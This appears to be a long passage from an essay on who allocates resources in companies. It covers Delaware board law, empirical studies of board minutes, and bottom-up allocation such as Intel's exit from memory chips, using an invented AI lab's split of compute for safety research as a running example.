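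Executives have much less authority of their own than their everyday influence suggests. Under section 142, officers get their titles and duties from the bylaws (the company's internal rules) or from a board resolution. One officer must keep the minutes, but the section does not require a company to have a chief executive, and neither section mentions a budget. A chief executive who divides 100 units of compute is using authority from the board, which can normally take it back.

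The directors have to act together, however. A single director has no right to order the head of product to give up six units. By default, a majority of the directors must attend a meeting, and a majority of those present must vote in favour. On a board of ten, four votes would be enough to pass an earmark if six directors attended.

Under section 141(c), the board can also give the job to a committee of one or more directors, which can exercise nearly all the board's powers. The main exceptions are changing the bylaws and approving matters that stockholders must vote on, such as most mergers. Three directors with a particular interest in compute could therefore set the split and approve every transfer above two units. They could consult outside experts but not give them a vote, because only directors can sit on the committee.

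Section 141(e) may encourage directors to rely on executives. It fully protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers and employees, so a director worried about being sued has little reason to commission a second set of figures. But it also covers advice from outside experts whom the company has chosen with reasonable care, so a board that hired its own compute auditor would be just as well protected.

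A controlling shareholder does not displace the board either. Laster cites an earlier case, *Schroeder*, in which the court treated choosing the chief executive as a core board function that stockholders could not take away by agreement. By the same reasoning, electing most of a lab's directors does not give a trust or nonprofit the right to instruct the lab's staff.

### What a board may hand over

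A board may delegate work to officers and employees, but it may not hand over a core decision and commit in advance to accept the result. In *Clarke Memorial College v. Monaghan Land* (1969), a board had let two officers decide whether to sell all of the company's assets, and on what terms, provided they got a minimum price. The court held the delegation invalid because what the officers thought best for the company might not be what the board would think best. *Clarke* does not prevent ordinary budget delegation, such as letting executives divide compute within an approved total, because those decisions are far smaller and the board can reverse them the next month.

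A more relevant case is *Bally's* (1997), in which a holding company had given a management firm "uninterrupted control" of its only asset, a casino. The board kept the right to approve the annual budget but could not unreasonably withhold approval. It could end the contract only if a lawyer advised that the directors' duties required it. Vice Chancellor Jacobs allowed a stockholder's challenge to proceed, mainly because the termination clause replaced the board's judgement with the lawyer's. He also objected that the directors could not initiate any action regarding the casino. The case suggests that a yearly vote on the budget may not be enough if the board has given up its other powers, though the ruling came too early in the litigation to settle how much control a board must keep.

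A contract can also make it expensive for a board to use powers it still has. The chief executive in *Grimes v. Donald* could leave with benefits of up to $20 million if he decided in good faith that the board had "unreasonably interfered" with his management. Chancellor William Allen called the term "ill-conceived" in 1995 but dismissed the challenge, because the directors could still overrule the chief executive and the company was rich enough to pay. If the invented lab had such a contract, its directors might hesitate to impose an earmark. In *Politan v. Masimo* (2023), where replacing only two directors would have triggered a payment of up to $1 billion, the court allowed a challenge to proceed.

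### Whether a shareholder can veto the budget

Laster's 2024 opinion concerned Ken Moelis, the founder and chief executive of the investment bank Moelis & Company. In April 2014, the day before its shares began trading, the company signed an agreement that required Moelis's written approval before the board took any of 18 kinds of action. One was adopting or materially amending the annual budget and business plans. Others included borrowing more than $20 million, appointing or removing senior officers, paying most dividends and renaming the company. By 2024 Moelis owned about 6.5% of the equity and had 40.4% of the votes.

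Laster held that the 18 approvals, taken together, violated section 141(a). He applied a test from *Abercrombie v. Davies* (1956), under which an agreement fails if it removes "in a very substantial way" the directors' duty to use their own best judgement. The company replied that every contract limits a board. A company with an exclusive supplier, for example, cannot freely buy from anyone else. Laster answered that section 141(a) applies to arrangements for governing a company, not to ordinary commerce. The Delaware Supreme Court had similarly said in *Grimes* that a board that decides to manufacture bricks has less freedom to make bottles but has not abdicated. On this view, a lab could promise a customer 20 units of compute without difficulty, but a promise to give its founder approval over the whole split would need closer examination.

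The company also argued that Moelis could only block decisions, not make them. Laster quoted Stephen Bainbridge's remark that "the power to review is the power to decide" and compared the directors to managers who bring proposals to a board. His argument is persuasive for 18 vetoes that cover nearly everything a board does, but less so for a budget veto alone, because in Aghion and Tirole's model a person with the right to refuse may know too little to use it.

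Laster did not rule on whether the budget approval requirement would have been valid on its own. The older cases suggest it was vulnerable, since courts struck down agreements that restricted only one important power, such as filling vacancies on the board. In 1921, a federal court applying Delaware law rejected an agreement that let a creditor choose a company's treasurer, with complete control over its funds, although a higher court later reversed that decision on other grounds. But Laster pointed out that Moelis could have obtained most of the same rights through the charter. Even a single "golden share" of preferred stock with special voting rights could have provided them.

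Delaware's legislature responded with section 122(18), which took effect on August 1, 2024. It allows a company to promise current or prospective stockholders that it will not take specified actions, or will take them only with someone's consent. The company must receive at least the minimum consideration that its board approves, and the terms must be ones that its charter could lawfully contain. A contract can therefore now create a budget veto without a stockholder vote to amend the charter. Directors still owe their usual duties when they sign such a contract and act under it.

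On January 20, 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court reversed Laster's decision without deciding whether the 18 approvals were valid. The law firm Potter Anderson's *W. Palm Beach Firefighters’ Pension Fund v. Moelis & Co* summarises the reasoning. A void act has no legal force and can be challenged at any time, while a voidable act stands unless somebody challenges it in time. The court held that the approvals were at most voidable because the company could have put them in its charter. The plaintiff sued almost nine years after the agreement, when the comparable time limit was three years. The court did not rely on section 122(18), because the legislature had excluded pending cases.

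The Delaware Supreme Court restored the Moelis founder's veto rights, according to Bloomberg Government's *Moelis Founder’s Veto Rights Restored by Delaware Top Court* (2026). In May 2026, the court applied the same reasoning to three consent rights at BRP Group in *BRP Group, Inc. v. Ruby Wagner* (2026). BRP and the main holder of those rights had already agreed that BRP's independent directors could override them if the directors decided unanimously and in good faith that this was best for the company and its stockholders. Such an override might suit a mission-controlled lab that wanted a budget veto but feared deadlock.

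A shareholder, including a trust or nonprofit that owns stock, can therefore hold a veto over the budget. The holder could reject a plan with 5 units for safety research, but could not replace it with a plan that has 15.

### How to make an earmark last

A board can easily adopt an earmark, and a later board can repeal it almost as easily. *Quickturn v. Shapiro* (1998) may limit directors' power to prevent that repeal. In that case, a board facing a hostile takeover had barred newly elected directors for six months from removing one of its defences. The Delaware Supreme Court struck down the rule because it limited the new board's power over a possible sale of the company, a matter of fundamental importance. A board could not be sure that a court would regard 15 units of compute as less fundamental.

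The law limits shareholders' power to impose an earmark through a bylaw. In *CA, Inc. v. AFSCME Employees Pension Plan* (2008), a pension fund proposed a bylaw requiring a software company to reimburse the election expenses of certain successful challengers for board seats. The court held that the bylaw would be unlawful because it could force directors to pay when their duties required them to refuse. A bylaw that reserved 15% of a lab's compute for safety research would probably need an exception for cases where following it would breach the directors' duties, and the directors would decide when to use that exception.

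| Where the earmark is written | Who adopts it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | Directors | A later board majority can repeal it |
| Stockholder bylaw | Stockholders | It may be invalid if directors cannot depart from it |
| Contract with a stockholder | Directors and that stockholder | The parties can agree to drop it |
| Charter | Directors, then stockholders | It is hard to correct if the amount proves wrong |

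The charter offers the most protection, because section 141(a) itself allows a charter to limit the board's powers. A charter provision would work better if it specified a share of compute rather than a fixed amount, since a fast-growing lab would have to keep amending a fixed amount.

### How courts judge the board's choices

Berle's second test concerns how directors use their power, and Delaware judges usually defer to directors on this. Under the business judgment rule, a court presumes that directors acted on an informed basis, in good faith and in the honest belief that their decision served the company. Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 141* traces the presumption to section 141(a), in which the legislature gave directors the power to manage. A judge who replaced the directors' budget with a better one would be exercising that power in their place.

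Suppose the lab's directors raise safety research from 15 units to 25, and the product loses customers as a result. A shareholder might prove that the decision cost $50 million and still lose the case, unless the directors had a conflict of interest, acted in bad faith or were grossly careless. Directors who cut safety research to 5 units would get the same protection. Fear of liability is therefore a poor reason for a board to leave dividing the budget to executives.

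The rule does require directors to inform themselves. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court found the directors of Trans Union grossly negligent for approving the company's sale at a two-hour meeting, after a 20-minute presentation by the chief executive. The legislature soon allowed companies to adopt charter clauses that free directors from paying damages for carelessness, and such clauses became common. To win damages for a board's inattention, shareholders now usually have to show bad faith, which is much harder.

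### The duty to oversee

The modern law on inattentive boards began with *Caremark* (1996). Caremark, a healthcare company, had paid about $250 million in fines and reimbursements after an investigation into payments to doctors who referred patients to it. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to prevent the misconduct. Chancellor Allen wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has an adequate system for keeping them informed. But he made liability hard to establish, requiring a "sustained or systematic failure of the board to exercise oversight". He thought Caremark's directors had probably met their duty, since the company had compliance policies and audits. He approved a settlement that required no payment to shareholders.

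In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court adopted this approach and explained that directors breach the duty if they completely fail to set up a reporting system, or if they set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) concerned a failure of the first kind. Listeria in ice cream made by Blue Bell Creameries had killed three people, and the company had recalled all its products. According to the complaint, the board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no procedure that required managers to report on it. Managers had received worrying test results that never reached the board. The directors heard about the company's operations in general, but the court did not think that was enough oversight of food safety, which it called "mission critical" to a company whose only product was ice cream. Similarly, a December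 budget presentation about revenue and spending, with a page on compute, would be a weak substitute for regular reports on the safety of an AI model.

In the Boeing case (2021), shareholders alleged failures of both kinds. Two of the company's 737 MAX aircraft had crashed within five months, killing 346 people. The shareholders said that no board committee had direct responsibility for aircraft safety, and that the board did not regularly discuss it and treated the first crash mainly as a publicity problem. Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn let the claims against the directors proceed. The directors later settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. As in *Marchand*, the court assumed for its ruling that the allegations were true, so neither ruling was a finding after a trial that the directors had broken their duty.

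In these cases, courts examine whether directors tried to learn about a central risk and whether they acted on warnings. A board that receives monthly reports on listeria and responds to them in good faith can meet its duty with a large cleaning budget or a small one. The duty can still affect spending indirectly, since directors who learn that the company is breaking the law may not let it continue, and stopping may cost money. But the lab's chief executive broke no law by moving the six units out of safety research. In *Citigroup* (2009), Chancellor William Chandler refused to use the oversight duty to hold directors liable for failing to see the business risk in subprime mortgages. A court would probably likewise reject a claim from an investor who complained only that a lab spent too little on safety research.

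### Public benefit corporations

Delaware law leaves directors of a public benefit corporation wide discretion over how to use its resources. Section 362 of the statute requires the company to name at least one specific public benefit in its charter. Section 365 requires directors to balance that benefit against other interests but does not specify how much weight to give each. A balancing decision satisfies the directors' duties if they are informed and disinterested and some person of ordinary, sound judgement would approve it.

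Directors could probably meet that standard by allocating 5, 15 or 25 units to safety research. In practice, the standard gives them more freedom because they can openly accept lower profits for the sake of the benefit, while an ordinary company's directors would need to connect the decision to the stockholders' long-term interests. It does not require directors to examine the split in any particular way, although section 366 requires the company to report to stockholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its stated benefit.

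Few people can enforce the balancing duty. Under section 365, directors owe no duty to members of the public merely because they have an interest in the stated benefit, and section 367 allows only stockholders who together own at least 2% of the shares to sue over the balancing duty. In a listed company, $2 million worth of shares is enough if that is less than 2%. For a company worth $100 billion, listing cuts the required stake from $2 billion to $2 million, which many investment funds could afford. But funds usually want a return and may be more likely to object to too much spending on the mission than to too little. State attorneys general can enforce the purposes of a charity that controls such a company, and OpenAI has made separate commitments to California's attorney general. A user harmed by an unsafe model might sue over the injury but could not use section 367 to demand more safety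 research.

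## What records and interviews show boards doing

Delaware law allows directors to divide the budget themselves, so those who leave the job to executives do so by choice or habit. Boards meet in private, so it is hard to find out which boards do what. Most studies infer what a board does from public data, such as who sits on it. Some researchers have interviewed directors instead, and a few have studied board minutes.

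### What American directors told interviewers

Myles Mace interviewed 50 directors of medium and large US companies for *Directors: Myth and Reality* (1971). According to *The Role of the Board in Firm Strategy* (Hendry and Kiel, 2004), he found that boards affected strategic decisions only in a crisis, and that chief executives controlled them the rest of the time. *The Theory and Practice of Boards* (Schwartz-Ziv) recounts that Mace also found a benefit that votes would not record, because chief executives had to review their business before each meeting in order to report on it to their peers.

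Jay Lorsch and Elizabeth MacIver interviewed directors and executives for *Pawns or Potentates* (1989) and also found that most boards had little power. In *From Meek to Mighty*, published in strategy+business, Jay Conger and Edward Lawler explain that outside directors often outnumbered insiders but gained little power from it because they met infrequently and knew one another only casually. Their strongest relationship was usually with the chief executive, who typically chaired the board, set its agenda and had a large say in choosing its members. According to Lorsch's *How Boardroom History Is Writing Its Future* (2014), directors thought it improper to criticise the chief executive in a meeting or to hold discussions without the chief executive present. They contributed to strategy mainly by helping the chief executive weigh options, and did not produce their own.

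Directors also disagreed about whether a company existed to make money for shareholders or to serve employees, customers and communities as well. Lorsch recalls that boards never settled the matter, so members of the same board argued from different premises. The textbook chapter *Governance Without a Shared Purpose?* quotes his finding that most directors "felt trapped in a dilemma" between their legal duty to shareholders and the company's long-run health. A board chosen for a mission should have less of this trouble if its members agree on what the mission requires.

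Interviews depend on memory and candour, and directors have a reason to exaggerate their influence. These directors mostly described their boards as weak, which makes their accounts easier to believe. But they were describing boards of several decades ago, and American boards have since become more independent and begun to meet without the chief executive.

### A year of minutes from eleven companies

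*What Do Boards Really Do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2011) is based on 4,758 pages of uncensored minutes from eleven Israeli companies, covering one year at each company between 2007 and 2009. The minutes record what each person said at 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings, so the study does not rely on participants' memories. The government owned nine of the companies outright and about half of each of the other two.

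Ministers appoint the directors of these companies, so, as in a mission-controlled lab, private investors do not choose the board. However, the law requires the companies to operate on business considerations. It also makes the board responsible for determining the budget. Directors earned $185 to $350 per meeting, and in practice their reappointment did not depend on their own performance or the company's. The chief executive could not be a director but attended almost every meeting.

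Schwartz-Ziv, who worked until 2010 for the government authority that oversees the companies, classified all 2,459 items in the minutes herself and checked her work at least twice. She sorted the items into 23 subjects and recorded whether the board made a decision or only received an update. She counted a subject as supervisory if the board's job was mainly to check other people's work, as with financial reports. Managerial subjects included budgets, business projects, strategy and the hiring or firing of executives. She counted an initiative as minor if the board slightly changed a proposal and as major if it helped define what the company should do.

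| What happened | Measured as a share of | Average company | Lowest and highest company |
|---|---|---|---|
| The subject was supervisory | All items | 66.9% | 44.7% and 88.1% |
| The board asked for more information | All items | 8.0% | 1.0% and 21.1% |
| The board took a minor initiative | All items | 4.7% | 0% and 10.9% |
| The board took a major initiative | All items | 3.4% | 0% and 7.7% |
| The board saw two or more options | Decisions | 1.0% | 0% and 4.6% |
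| The decision departed at least partly from the chief executive's proposal | Decisions | 2.5% | 0% and 7.9% |
| The vote was not unanimous | Decisions | 3.3% | 0% and 18.8% |

These figures come from the tables of the 2011 working paper. Its abstract gives 3.3% as the rate at which boards disagreed with the chief executive, but that is the share of votes that were not unanimous. The abstract of the journal version, *What do boards really do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2013), gives the correct rate of 2.5%. NBER's digest of the working paper, *What Do Boards Really Do?* (2012), mentions nine companies instead of eleven. It also repeats the paper's statement that boards received more updates than they made decisions. But the paper's count of votes by subject adds up to 1,422 decisions, which leaves only 1,037 updates. Updates did outnumber decisions by two to one on business issues.

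The finding that two-thirds of the items were supervisory depends heavily on how Schwartz-Ziv sorted them. She counted contracts and purchases as supervisory, along with personnel and benefits, although both categories involve spending money. Moving these 664 items to the managerial side would reduce the supervisory share from 69% to 42%. The finding that boards rarely disagreed with the chief executive depends much less on such choices. Many decisions were formalities, such as approving the minutes of the last meeting, but even without them, the boards departed from the chief executive's proposal only about 3% of the time.

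At more than half of the companies, the board did not see two options for a decision even once in the year, although Schwartz-Ziv counted cases where the chief executive had already recommended one of them. Theory predicts that directors will usually see a single plan, because executives know more and choose what to pass on. The directors also seem to have been partly responsible, since those who asked for alternatives usually wanted a clear recommendation too. At one company, people inside and outside the firm disagreed about assumptions that would dramatically change its financial reports, and the board had to choose between two sets. The directors refused and told the parties to agree on one, and chose only after the dispute had dragged on for months.

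Boards asked for more information, took an initiative or departed from the chief executive's proposal in 63% of meetings but on only 19% of items, as the average meeting covered six items. Some of this activity was about small matters. One board spent two meetings on which employees should get company cars and of what type, compared its policy with those of other companies, and wrote a new one. At another company, the chief executive had to replace a major strategic partner. He kept the board informed of the negotiations, chose the new partner himself and announced his choice as an update. The directors voted on the legal papers two meetings later.

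Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach call such boards "active monitors". They conclude that models in which boards assess and occasionally replace the chief executive describe reality better than those of Adams and Ferreira or Harris and Raviv, in which boards may choose a project or the size of an investment. The counts are too lopsided for it to matter much that Weisbach helped to write one of the models that did well. A stronger objection is that a shortage of options in the minutes also fits Adams and Ferreira's model, in which a chief executive facing a strict board doesn't tell it which projects are worth considering.

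### What the boards did about budgets

The minutes contain 106 items about budgets, including updates and proposed changes, or about ten per company. They make it possible to compare how boards treated budgets with how they treated other subjects.

| Subject | Items | Board asked for more information | Board took an initiative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | 106 | 18 | 10 |
| Business projects | 174 | 24 | 15 |
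| Contracts and purchases | 319 | 45 | 28 |
| Audit | 273 | 71 | 45 |
| Appointing or dismissing an executive | 68 | 0 | 25 |
| Strategy | 15 | 4 | 3 |

Boards asked for more information on 17% of budget items, compared with 11% of all items. They took an initiative on 9% of budget items, which is about the usual rate. This was fewer than one budget initiative per company per year, even though the law required these boards to set the budget. They took an initiative on 37% of items about appointing or dismissing an executive. Business Roundtable's division of work, in which directors choose the managers and review their plans, fits these numbers fairly well.

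At two of the companies, the directors thought the chief executive's proposed budget was much too large. One board told its chief executive to draw up a new budget with large cuts, some of which the directors specified. The other board backed down and approved the budget after its chief executive replied that interfering with the annual budget came close to a vote of no confidence. Both boards had the same legal power, but the second would have had to risk losing its chief executive to cut the budget.

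Boards sometimes removed chief executives, though outsiders could not always tell. Four of the eleven companies replaced their chief executive that year or were in the process of doing so, and at least two of the departures looked voluntary but were not. One young chief executive was good at launching projects but bad at running daily operations. His performance figures became so poor that he stopped reporting them to the board, so for a time he controlled which figures the directors saw. The directors took many months to agree that he was the wrong person for the job. Some of them told him so, he found another job, and the company publicly thanked him for his contribution.

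### When boards become more active

Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach also compared meetings statistically, allowing for differences in the number and background of the directors present. The odds that a decision would depart from the chief executive's proposal were about four times as high in committees as at full board meetings. The odds that a board would take an initiative were about twice as high when the company had no serving chief executive. Each additional director at a meeting made disagreement with the chief executive about 20% more likely.

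Meetings with a larger share of outside directors produced fewer initiatives, fewer requests for information and less disagreement with the chief executive. The study defines outside directors as people who worked for neither the government nor the company. One possible reason for the pattern is that officials on the board could draw on what their ministries knew, and employees on what they saw at work. This would support the view that directors need information more than independence, but the study covered only eleven companies, so the pattern may reflect other differences between them.

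*Does the Gender of Directors Matter?* (Schwartz-Ziv, 2012) used minutes of the same 402 meetings and found that boards with at least three men and three women present were about twice as likely as others to request information and to take an initiative. This too is a correlation, but it is further evidence that boards with the same formal powers use them to different degrees.

*Commanding board of director attention* (Tuggle et al., 2010) analysed hundreds of board meeting transcripts and found that directors paid more attention to monitoring when company performance fell below its past level and less when it rose above it. They also monitored less if the chief executive chaired the board, partly because the chair controlled the agenda. A fast-growing company whose chief executive chairs the board is therefore likely to receive relatively little scrutiny.

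Newer research uses minutes from other settings. *Inside the Boardroom* (Bennett, Puri and Soto, 2024) uses those of American community banks. *Board meetings dynamics and information diffusion*, by Bonini and co-authors, uses those of Italian listed companies, which must publish minutes when their boards vote on price-sensitive matters. Such votes are a poor guide to how a board handles an ordinary budget, and a company that knows it must publish its minutes may write them differently. Neither small banks nor state-owned utilities closely resemble an AI lab, where the scarce resource is compute and its best use may change within months.

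### British directors who got involved earlier

Terry McNulty and Andrew Pettigrew (1999) reached a more favourable view of boards after interviewing 108 directors of UK companies. They studied how part-time directors influenced capital investment proposals, such as acquisitions, joint ventures and sales of businesses. Hendry and Kiel set out the three levels of involvement that McNulty and Pettigrew found.

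All the boards took strategic decisions, which meant accepting a finished proposal, rejecting it or sending it back for changes. Some also shaped proposals while executives were still preparing them. An executive might try out an idea on a few directors, who would question its assumptions or advise caution. Executives also "sieved" their proposals, dropping or changing those they did not expect the board to approve. A minority of boards influenced strategy continuously. They decided how the company would develop its strategy, questioned managers' intentions and monitored what followed.

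Even these boards rarely came up with the strategy themselves, except at companies that were in crisis, performing poorly or formerly owned by the state. Philip Stiles and Bernard Taylor (2001) found much the same from four case studies and interviews with 51 directors. Boards set the limits within which managers developed strategy, and often changed proposals through questions and advice. *In the driver's seat or rubber stamp?* applied McNulty and Pettigrew's three levels to interviews with 20 board members in Australia and found directors influencing both the content of strategy and how companies developed it.

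Directors' own accounts of their influence should be discounted somewhat. *The Contribution, Power and Influence of Part‐time Board Members* (1996), based on 29 interviews, reports only that its subjects "claim to have exerted influence" on a broad range of issues. In surveys of US and European companies that Hendry and Kiel cite, boards reported spending a median of 25% of their meeting time on strategy, but in the Israeli minutes, strategy accounted for 15 of 2,459 items. A strategy discussion can last much longer than a vote on a lease, and Schwartz-Ziv used a narrow definition of strategy, but these differences probably don't explain the whole gap. Directors may well remember the discussions they found important better than the hours they spent approving contracts.

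### What minutes leave out

Minutes rarely cover what happens between meetings. A chief executive may call three directors, learn that they dislike a proposal, and drop it before it reaches an agenda. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach acknowledge this gap in their study of board minutes. They had to interview directors to learn how two chief executives had been pushed out. The minutes also often did not show whether directors received the information they had asked for, since companies tend to supply it outside the boardroom.

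Their counts also give every item the same weight, so rejecting an acquisition counts the same as approving a contract, even though it could matter more than approving fifty. And a vote to approve a budget is no evidence of how the company spent the money afterwards. In the invented AI lab, the minutes of the December meeting would show 15 units of compute for safety research, but not that only 9 were left by autumn.

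Minutes of American companies may be less informative than the Israeli ones, because companies write them partly for judges. *Minutes Are Worth the Minutes* (Strine, 2024) explains that Delaware courts give more weight to minutes that are thorough, consistent and written at the time. That encourages companies to record the reasons for a decision, but in a form that will help in court. *Board minutes under the microscope*, by the law firm Kennedys, also advises companies to note that the board received legal advice without summarising it.

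### Passive directors or careful executives

Boards that agree with the chief executive 97.5% of the time may be passive, perhaps because directors lack the knowledge to object or prefer to avoid a quarrel. Or executives may adjust their proposals in advance to what the board will accept.

In the invented lab, a chief executive who wanted to spend 5 units on safety research might propose 15 because they expected the directors to refuse 5. The directors would pass that plan unanimously, just as they would if the chief executive had wanted 15. If executives adjust their plans to what they expect their boards to accept, the refusal rate measures how often they guess wrong, and even a powerful board would never refuse a plan from a chief executive who could predict its decisions.

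There is good evidence that executives make such adjustments. British directors described it, and in the Israeli companies, committees departed from the chief executive's proposals more often than full boards did, and they often considered a matter first. In an online summary of their study, Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach suggest that chief executives with larger boards may find it harder to win directors over before a meeting, which would help explain why those boards disagreed more.

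The evidence of passivity is also strong. The Israeli directors often argued before a vote, but many who were still unconvinced voted with the majority. Arguments that changed a proposal during the meeting should appear in Schwartz-Ziv's records as partial disagreements or at least minor initiatives, and both were uncommon. The board that gave way over the budget had objected openly before approving the original plan.

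Earlier drafts of a plan, or the plans that one chief executive submitted to two different boards, would help to distinguish the two explanations. Without such evidence, it is reasonable to think that both are partly right and that their importance depends on the decision. Executives have a reason to anticipate directors' views when they need the board's approval and know what the directors want. McNulty and Pettigrew studied acquisitions and other large investments, which usually meet both conditions. The division of compute within an approved total may meet neither. The lab's chief executive did not need to guess how the board would vote on moving six units out of safety research, because the transfer never came before the board.

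## How money and capacity are divided below the board

The chief executive of the invented lab moved the six units personally. In a larger organisation, someone further down might have moved them without the chief executive knowing any more about it than the board did. Chief executives depend on subordinates for information much as boards depend on chief executives, so they too approve many choices that others have already made. Researchers have followed such choices up through companies and asked executives who makes them.

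### How a proposal reaches the top

Joseph Bower of Harvard Business School did the classic field study, *Managing the Resource Allocation Process* (1970), inside a large diversified manufacturer. He found that people at different levels settled different parts of each investment decision, whereas textbooks describe top managers ranking the available investments by expected return and funding the best.

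People close to a product defined each project. They noticed, for instance, that a factory could not meet next year's expected orders, and they worked out what to build, how big to make it and which forecasts would justify it. Their superiors seldom knew enough to redo this work. A middle manager, usually the head of a division, then decided whether to back the project. Division heads' reputations depended on the projects they backed, so they put forward only those they expected to succeed. By the time a proposal reached the top, it had a respected sponsor and favourable figures. Top managers mostly judged the sponsor and approved the proposal almost as a formality.

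In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the top managers had formal authority over investment, but middle managers had much of the real authority. The invented lab could work the same way. Suppose a safety researcher believes four units of compute would settle an important question. The head of safety research, who asked for a lot last year and had little to show for it, leaves the experiment out of the request for 20 units. The chief executive never gets to decide on the experiment because nobody has mentioned it.

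Top managers still influenced these choices through what Bower called the structural context, which includes how a company groups its activities, measures results and rewards managers. A division head whose bonus depends on this year's profit has little reason to back a project that will lose money for three years. Top managers can change which projects division heads propose by changing the bonus.

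Subordinates could also get around the approval process. In one of Bower's stories, the managers of a division had heard informally that headquarters would not welcome a new plant. They built it anyway, using orders that each fell below the $50,000 limit for seeking consent. Headquarters found out when the division asked for a chimney, which cost more than the limit and could not be split. Similarly, if a lab's board required consent for any transfer of more than two units of compute, an executive could move two units on three occasions. To prevent this, the limit would need to apply to the total moved over the year.

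### How Intel left the memory business

The best-known case of allocation from below is Intel's exit from memory chips, which Robert Burgelman of Stanford analysed in *Fading Memories* (1994). Intel had built its business on DRAMs, the chips that serve as a computer's working memory. It also made microprocessors, which put a computer's central processing unit on a single chip. In the early 1980s, top managers still regarded memory as the company's main business, even as Intel struggled to match Japanese manufacturers' prices for memory chips.

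Intel made its chips on wafers, thin silicon discs that each hold many chips, and could use factory capacity for either product. Mollona (2017), in *How visible is the visible hand of top management in strategic renewals*, describes the official rule for dividing that capacity as "maximize-margin-per-wafer". According to Innovation Zen's *Strategy and Resource Allocation* (2006), a blog post and so a weak source for such details, production managers met every month to apply it, using sales forecasts from the sales department and profit margins from the finance department.

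Suppose a factory following this rule can process 1,000 wafers a month. Its planners fill the highest-margin orders first.

| | First year | Second year | Third year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin on a wafer of memory chips | $2,000 | $1,000 | $200 |
| Margin on a wafer of microprocessors | $1,500 | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| Memory wafers ordered | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| Microprocessor wafers ordered | 300 | 500 | 900 |
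| Wafers assigned to memory | 800 | 500 | 100 |
| Wafers assigned to microprocessors | 200 | 500 | 900 |

Memory falls from 80% of output to 10% because the planners keep applying the same rule as prices change. Customers want as much memory as before, and nobody has decided to leave the business.

Something similar happened at Intel. According to Lécuyer's *Confronting the Japanese Challenge* (2019), Burgelman dated the company's effective exit from memory to 1983 and 1984. Burgelman's teaching case *Intel Corporation (A) The DRAM Decision* (2005) reports that top managers were still considering whether to leave at the end of 1984, and Stanford University News Service's *Balancing tradition with innovation main task for managers* puts the public announcement in 1985. The consulting firm Innosight describes the conversation that settled the matter in its summary of an article by Bower and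 Clark Gilbert. Andy Grove, Intel's president, asked Gordon Moore, its chief executive, what they would do if they had just acquired the company, and Moore answered that they would get out of memory. By then, memory accounted for only 4% of Intel's sales.

Memory projects still took up a third of Intel's research spending. *Paranoia Principle* (Fleschner, 2010) quotes Grove's recollection that production planners had been shifting capacity to microprocessors while middle managers in strategic planning wrote reports that had no bearing on what the company did. Intel's best development staff remained on memory. Grove called this mismatch "strategic dissonance" and said top managers were "at each other's throats" over the decision to leave the memory business.

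Intel's planners divided factory capacity by a rule that took account of falling margins, and capacity shifted early. Research money and engineers stayed with the official strategy until top managers changed it. Intel's leaders therefore had real power over research resources while they were losing control of factory capacity. Anyone studying who allocates resources at an AI lab should likewise ask about compute and researchers separately.

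The historian Lécuyer is more cautious, writing that Burgelman "claimed" that middle managers had in effect made the choice. He objects that most explanations of Intel's recovery neglect manufacturing. Intel's factories were inefficient, and its memory chips cost much more to make than those of its Japanese competitors. In 1986, about 75% of the chips Japanese firms produced were usable, compared with 60% for American firms making similar chips. If Intel had made memory at lower cost, planners using the same rule might have kept more capacity for it. The margins that guided their choices reflected years of top managers' decisions about factories. Lécuyer also notes that Moore and Grove themselves made a major decision in 1985 to stop letting other companies manufacture Intel's newest microprocessor.

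Intel's case is also famous because the company did well afterward. A company whose planners left a business because of its current margins, and so missed its later success, would be a less popular teaching case. Burgelman's study is strong evidence that middle managers can change a company's direction before its leaders do, but it cannot show how often this happens or whether the results are usually good.

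### Whoever writes the rule

Intel's planners followed a rule that set what to maximise, using numbers from the sales and finance departments, so nobody at the monthly meeting had to decide what kind of company Intel should be. The people who write such a rule therefore set much of the strategy, whether or not they see it that way, and the people who estimate the margins can also affect the result.

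*Strategy Is Destiny*, Burgelman's book based on twelve years of research at Intel, includes allocation rules among the tools top managers can use to keep a growing company's actions in line with its strategy. A chief executive who writes the rule can influence thousands of small decisions without attending the meetings. But if the strategy changes and the rule does not, managers will go on carrying out the old strategy.

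Suppose the invented lab gives compute first to whichever activity is expected to earn the most revenue per unit. Product would earn $3 million per unit, new models $2 million and safety research nothing. Product requests 60 units, new models 55 and safety research 20, but only 100 are available, so product gets 60, new models get 40 and safety research gets none. If the board reserves 15 units for safety research before anyone applies the rule, product still gets 60 and new models get 25. An earmark like this changes the rule itself, and here all 15 units come from the activity ranked second. A public promise, such as OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20% of its compute to work on controlling superintelligent AI, affects who gets compute only once it is part of the rule that people use to schedule the computers.

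According to Stanford GSB (1996), Burgelman and Grove advised that managers who want to forgo immediate profits for "strategic reasons" should bear the burden of proof. That is sensible for a chipmaker whose managers are attached to a declining product. In an AI lab, safety researchers would have to prove their case every time, while the head of product would need only a sales forecast. A board with a mission could reverse the burden by making executives justify any transfer of resources out of safety research.

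Burgelman's broader advice, quoted by Stanford University News Service, raises the same difficulty. He says that "internal selection must reflect external selection pressures", which come from customers and competitors. Intel's investors wanted it to respond to those pressures, but people give a nonprofit or trust control of a company partly so that the company can resist some of them. An allocation rule that helped Intel adapt could therefore lead a mission-controlled company away from its purpose, even if every manager applied it honestly.

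Rules do not determine everything. Burgelman observed that large amounts of money continued to flow to Intel's core business after microprocessors had become more profitable. Mollona represents this delay in a computer simulation based on Burgelman's work. Let A be the core business's share of investment and F the share it would get under the financial rule. F is 1 if the core business earns the higher return and 0 if the new business does. The actual share changes at the rate

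(F − A)/s,

where s is the time the company takes to adjust. Suppose the core business has 90% of investment when its return falls below that of the new business, so that F drops to 0. If s is six months, it still has about 33% after six months and 12% after a year. Mollona assumed this pattern rather than measuring it, but it shows how a company can have adopted a new priority long before its spending matches.

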